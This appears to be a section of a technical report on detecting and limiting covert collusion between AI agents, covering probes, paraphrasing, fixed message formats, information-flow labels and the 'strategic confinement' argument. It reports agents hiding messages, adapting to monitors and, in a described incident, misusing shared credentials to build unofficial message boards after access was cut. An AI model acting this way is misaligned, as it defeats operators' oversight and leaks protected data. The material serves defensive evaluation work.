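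πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an operator runs Mohsin and Rahman's best probe for decisions on 10,000 episodes, 10 of which are collusive. At 45% recall, it catches 4.5 of the 10 on average. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 innocent episodes. Roughly 4% of these 104 or so alerts are correct. In a benchmark where half the episodes are collusive, 98% of the same probe's alerts would be correct.

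A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more collusion. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probe's recall was 24%. The operator would then get about 12 alerts, 2.4 of them correct, and miss 7.6 of the 10 collusive episodes. With either threshold, most flagged agents are innocent. An alert is a reason to investigate an episode further, for example by swapping the agents' messages or measuring the steganographic gap, which compares what the receiver and an outside reader gain from a message.

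### Controls for a sound test

A test of a collusion detector should include innocent agents that resemble colluders in every way but one. Besides refusers, Mohsin and Rahman used agents that coordinated in private for an honest reason and agents that openly preferred the target option. They also tried a classifier that used only surface features, such as message length and speaking order. It separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but from refusers with only 0.54. If such a classifier does nearly as well as the detector, the assessor has learned little about collusion.

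The assessor should score every attempt, including failures, before the outcome is known, and repeat the scoring with the instruction to collude removed. Some tests should use agents that reached different decisions from the same prompt, and others should use agents with a collusive goal that appears in no prompt. Cases where collusion arose without instructions are especially valuable because a deployed agent's system prompt is unlikely to state a plan to collude. The assessor should also run text monitors on the same episodes, because on one published set where the agents colluded openly, Mohsin and Rahman's probe performed at chance while a word-count classifier reached 0.89.

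Thresholds should be tested separately from how well a monitor ranks episodes. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between the committee and code-review tasks, it still ranked episodes well, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.99, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% on one task and 4.0% on the other. At 4%, the operator in the example would face about 400 false alerts instead of 100. Resetting the threshold requires only honest episodes from the new task. Tests should also include agents that know about the monitor. In one such test, recall at a fixed threshold fell from 87% to 71%, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

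Finally, the assessor needs enough innocent episodes to measure a low false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent innocent episodes, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 episodes, and below 0.1% about 3,000. NARCBench's card game has 20 honest games, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have a false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

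## Narrowing the channel and limiting the harm

An operator can weaken a hidden signal without detecting it first. Rewriting messages, restricting their format, and limiting agents' memory and access to secrets all reduce how much can get through. These measures also hinder honest agents, so an assessor should ask how much of the leak each one stops and how much useful work it prevents.

### Rewriting the messages

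Paraphrasing puts another model between the sender and the receiver to restate each message in new words. This tends to destroy information held only in the original wording, even if the operator does not know the code.

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) hid random bits in models' answers, had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the answers, and tried to recover the bits. Llama 2 7B's answers to open-ended questions had an average entropy of 783 bits, roughly the most their wording could have hidden. After paraphrasing, nearly all the hiding methods carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

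Paraphrasing reduced the quality score of answers to open-ended questions by 8%, but on mathematics problems the rewritten answers kept almost all of GPT-4's lead over the weaker model that rewrote them. Paraphrasing also added about 5% to the cost of running GPT-4 and 50% to the delay, at October 2023 prices and speeds. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to decode a hidden message and pass it on, but a weak paraphraser may also misinterpret the text. In computer code, for example, it may make unsafe changes.

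In those tests, the hiding methods could not adapt to the paraphraser. Later results are less encouraging. Mathew and colleagues found that paraphrasing did not fully prevent the hidden communication produced by their training methods. Dineen and colleagues tested paraphrasing in the incident-response task, where the receiver must identify one of four connections from the sender's summary. A separate GPT-5.6 Sol agent, which saw only the public report and the summary, paraphrased the summary.

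Roger and Greenblatt's formula converts the receiver's accuracy into bits per message:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

Here n is the length of the payload in bits and f is the share of payloads that the receiver recovers. The formula assumes that wrong guesses are spread evenly across the other possible payloads. With four connections, n is 2.

| Summaries the receiver saw | Accuracy | Bits per message |
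|---|---|---|
| Established code, original wording | 98.8% | 1.9 |
| Established code, rewritten | 45% | 0.14 |
| Rewritten from the first round, weakest pair | 75% | 0.8 |
| Rewritten from the first round, other two pairs | 87.5% | 1.3 |

Rewriting removed over 90% of the information from an established code. When the agents learned with the paraphraser already on, it removed only about 37% to 60%, compared with three matching pairs without rewriting, which reached 100% accuracy. Rewriting did slow the agents down, and all three rewritten pairs were behind their matches at round 20. Three pairs with 16 final decisions each are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that testing on an established code can make paraphrasing look much safer than it is. An assessor should switch the paraphraser on before the agents first interact and let them work for as long as they would in real use.

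Some rewrites also changed the facts. In 45 of the 160 rewritten summaries from the established games, logs that were available or awaiting review were described as under active review. A customer reading this might wait for results from a review that nobody had started. Among 28 rewrites that the researchers judged faithful, the receiver's correct answers still fell from 28 to 12, so these errors do not explain the fall in accuracy.

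### Fixed formats

If a model can send only messages from an approved menu, the size of the menu limits how much information it can send, whatever code it uses. One choice among M messages carries at most log₂ M bits, so a menu of four carries at most 2 bits per message, and 50 such messages carry at most 100 bits. The assessor can calculate this limit without reading any of the messages.

The calculation has to include everything the sender controls. If the sender may also stay silent, it has five options, which carry up to 2.3 bits, and it can convey more by choosing when to write. For a form, the assessor multiplies the number of options in each field. A date within the next 30 days, a quantity from 1 to 100 and a yes-or-no answer give 30 × 100 × 2 = 6,000 combinations, or about 12.6 bits. Adding a free-text box raises the limit considerably.

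Limiting agents to a small menu of messages does not stop them from passing on a small secret. In the simpler game that Dineen and colleagues ran, two Sol agents used a menu of four sentences to communicate a secret with four possible values. All four sentences stated the same facts, so the task needed only one of them. When the researchers replaced the final summaries in the incident-response task with one standard reply, accuracy fell to 27.5%, about the level of guessing. An operator should therefore allow only one wording for each set of public facts and, where possible, have software fill it in.

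*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system that restricts messages in both directions. The system converts each incoming message into a closed set of fields and checks them with software, which removes persuasive framing and embedded instructions. It sends out only as much detail as the task requires. For instance, a travel agent might learn that a customer is free in the second week of May without seeing the customer's calendar.

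Fixed message formats work best for routine exchanges. An agent limited to a fixed form cannot report a problem that the form's designer did not expect, and each field added for such problems restores some of the capacity for hidden signals.

### Memory, feedback and partners

Agents that learn a code from experience depend on memory and feedback, so an operator can limit both. Clearing the receiver's history kept Sol agents from doing better than chance, and withholding all feedback had the same effect when Claude Sonnet 5 sent messages to Sol.

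Partial limits on memory are less reliable. Dineen and colleagues shortened the memory after the agents had learned a code, and the agents needed only eight rounds of it to keep using the code. This result does not show whether a short memory would have stopped the code from forming. Changing partners should help against codes that only one pair of agents shares.

None of these measures removes a code that both agents already expect, so an operator who relies on pairing agents with new partners should first test how well agents that have never interacted understand each other's hidden signals.

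The experiments scored the agents on whether the secret got through, so they do not show how much losing memory and feedback would impair ordinary work. The harm could be large, since agents also use the same history to learn what their partners need and which mistakes to avoid. An operator can measure it by running the permitted task with full, shortened and empty histories. Where agents must keep learning, withholding only the feedback that depends on the secret may be enough.

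### Blocking flows by label

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label over to anything derived from it, and checks the label before data leaves the system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model agents. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source.

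This approach works well against hidden signals because the check does not depend on wording. In the incident-response task, software would label the malicious connection as readable only by the security company. Once the sender had read it, everything the sender wrote would carry the same label, and the software would block its summary to the customer even if the text looked innocent. The customer could still get a summary from a second agent that had never seen the finding.

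Blocking this much can make an agent useless, so Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES that hides restricted data from the model planning the agent's actions. The planner can pass a hidden document to a tool by name without reading it. It can also query a separate model, which has no tools, about the document and restrict the answer to a fixed type. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, although 100 of them can carry up to 100 bits.

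They measured the cost on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, using GPT-4o and no attacks.

| Tasks completed | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

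The checks reduced the number of tasks completed by less for FIDES than for the ordinary agent, but FIDES with checks still completed fewer tasks in every area than an ordinary agent without them. The loss was smaller with a better model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with checks on.

Telling the agent about the rules also helps. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that knows the labels and policies and plans around them. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced the number of human approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Some of that reduction comes from combining approvals. If an email from an untrusted source contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

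*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the command line, where one command can read many files and contact many servers. The software tracks what each command reads and holds back file changes and network requests that would break a rule. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe, Flowsh cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on office-style work and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. However, it completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively. Users should also pay more attention to each request when there are fewer of them. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent.

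Flowsh also stores labels with files, so an agent that reads a file in a later session inherits its restrictions. This matters when agents leave notes for one another in shared storage.

These systems have two limits for an assessor concerned with collusion. First, they treat the planning model as trusted, because their designers wanted to stop outsiders from hijacking an agent. Some of their policies let an agent send confidential data to people not on the data's list of readers, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision. A colluding agent could meet that condition, so the operator has to enforce the list of readers in every case.

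Second, the checks stop data from flowing out directly, but an observer can still learn something from which actions an agent takes, in what order or at what time. Costa and colleagues considered a rule that would cover the choice and order of actions, but rejected it because it would essentially forbid an agent to call any tool that might change public data after calling one that might have read a secret. This leaves a small channel, and the operator has to decide whether its size matters.

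### When one bit does the damage

In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt argued that a correct limit on how many bits can leak may still be little help in judging the harm. Designers usually multiply a channel's capacity by the number of messages to get the most information that can leak, then tend to assume that a small leak does little damage. That is reasonable for an ordinary program, which would not normally single out the most damaging part of a record to leak.

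An agent that understands the data can work out which yes-or-no fact would do the most harm and use the channel to send only that fact. The receiver has to know which question the bit answers, but if both agents know enough about the world to pick out the same fact independently, the sender only needs to send the answer. Schroeder de Witt calls this the strategic confinement problem, after Lampson's confinement problem.

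By this argument, a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, so it does not choose what to leak according to the consequences.
- The agents share too little knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

An assessor will struggle to prove that either of the first two conditions holds for capable language models, because they reason about consequences and often share expectations. The capacity condition is measurable, but it can be extremely strict. If 1% of patients have a disease, the entropy of whether a given patient has it is only 0.08 bits, and the whole exchange would have to carry less than that.

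Suppose a clinic's agent arranges payment with an insurer's agent and must not reveal whether the patient has an inherited disease. The operator replaces their free conversation with one choice from a menu of four messages. This may cut the channel's capacity from hundreds of bits to 2, but revealing whether the patient has the disease takes at most 1 bit, so the worst-case harm is unchanged. The reasons an insurer would care about inherited disease are also common knowledge, which makes the diagnosis an obvious fact for the agents to signal. Here Schroeder de Witt's argument holds, and narrowing the channel further helps little unless the operator closes it almost completely.

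Now suppose the secret is a file of 10,000 payment card numbers. A 16-digit number carries about 50 bits, because the last digit is a check digit that follows from the others. The agents could send 100 bits a day, or two card numbers, with 50 messages from the same menu. Sending the whole file would take more than 13 years. The harm grows roughly with the number of cards leaked, so the old reasoning works and the menu is a good defence.

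Not every long secret behaves like the card file. If 100 bits of a 128-bit encryption key leak, the remaining 28 bits allow only about 270 million possible keys, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. An assessor should therefore consider how much damage the first few leaked bits would do, as well as the length of the secret.

### What an operator can still rule out

Schroeder de Witt accepts that limits on information still hold and that ordinary reductions in capacity are often enough when harm is spread over many bits. A limit of 100 bits prevents agents from copying a customer database, a long document or a model's weights, whatever code they invent. Few other measures can be shown to rule out such serious losses with so simple a calculation.

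His argument also concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often agents would choose the most damaging fact. The experiments by Dineen and colleagues show that a secret can pass through a 2-bit menu, but the task directed both agents to that secret by rewarding the receiver for acting on it. The experiments do not show that agents would search a large record for its most harmful fact and settle on the same one.

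The most dependable protection is to keep the secret from the agent. The clinic could give the agent that talks to the insurer only the treatment code and the price, and leave the medical record with a separate system. The agent then can't reveal the diagnosis through a hidden signal unless it can infer it. The operator also has to check for clues, since a treatment code or an appointment with a particular specialist may point to the disease. If the agent needs those clues to do its job, this protection is incomplete.

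An operator can also limit what the receiver can do. If software calculates the insurance price from a fixed list of approved fields, a leaked diagnosis cannot change the price. The insurer's agent could still record the diagnosis or pass it on, so the operator would have to restrict those actions too. Schroeder de Witt similarly concludes that a security argument must cover which joint actions are still possible after a small leak. He admits that it is much less clear how to govern what agents know in common than how to control their access to data.

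### An official message board

Closing channels one at a time can fail when agents have a strong reason to communicate. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents wrote their first notes in the company's package store using shared credentials OpenAI had given them to install software. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed those credentials from new jobs and restricted agents' requests, but by 8 July agents had started another message board in the store.

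One proposal is to give agents an official message board that the operator records and monitors. Agents would have a legitimate place to ask for things such as missing files, and staff would get an early sign that a task was impossible. OpenAI does not regard communication between agents as a problem in itself.

An official board would also make the rule easier to teach. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that new training will teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside sanctioned channels. This training requires a clear boundary between sanctioned and unsanctioned channels.

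There are good reasons to doubt that an official board would help. If, as OpenAI believes, the unauthorised contact grew out of training in collaboration, practice on an official board could make agents more likely to look for unofficial ones. The board would also let agents spread bad goals and combine their efforts, as they did in July. Monitoring it would help only if staff recognised what the messages meant, which they failed to do with the improvised board. Agents that wanted to hide something could post their ordinary requests on the official board and send the rest elsewhere, or hide a second meaning in the official messages.

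An operator can test whether an official board replaces hidden channels by giving matched groups of agents the same tasks, some of them impossible, with and without the board. The test should count messages sent through every other route, including shared files and folder names. If the groups with the board send fewer of these messages, the board is replacing hidden channels. If they send as many or more, it has only given the agents another way to coordinate. Because the effect may come through training, the operator should repeat the comparison on models trained with and without the board.
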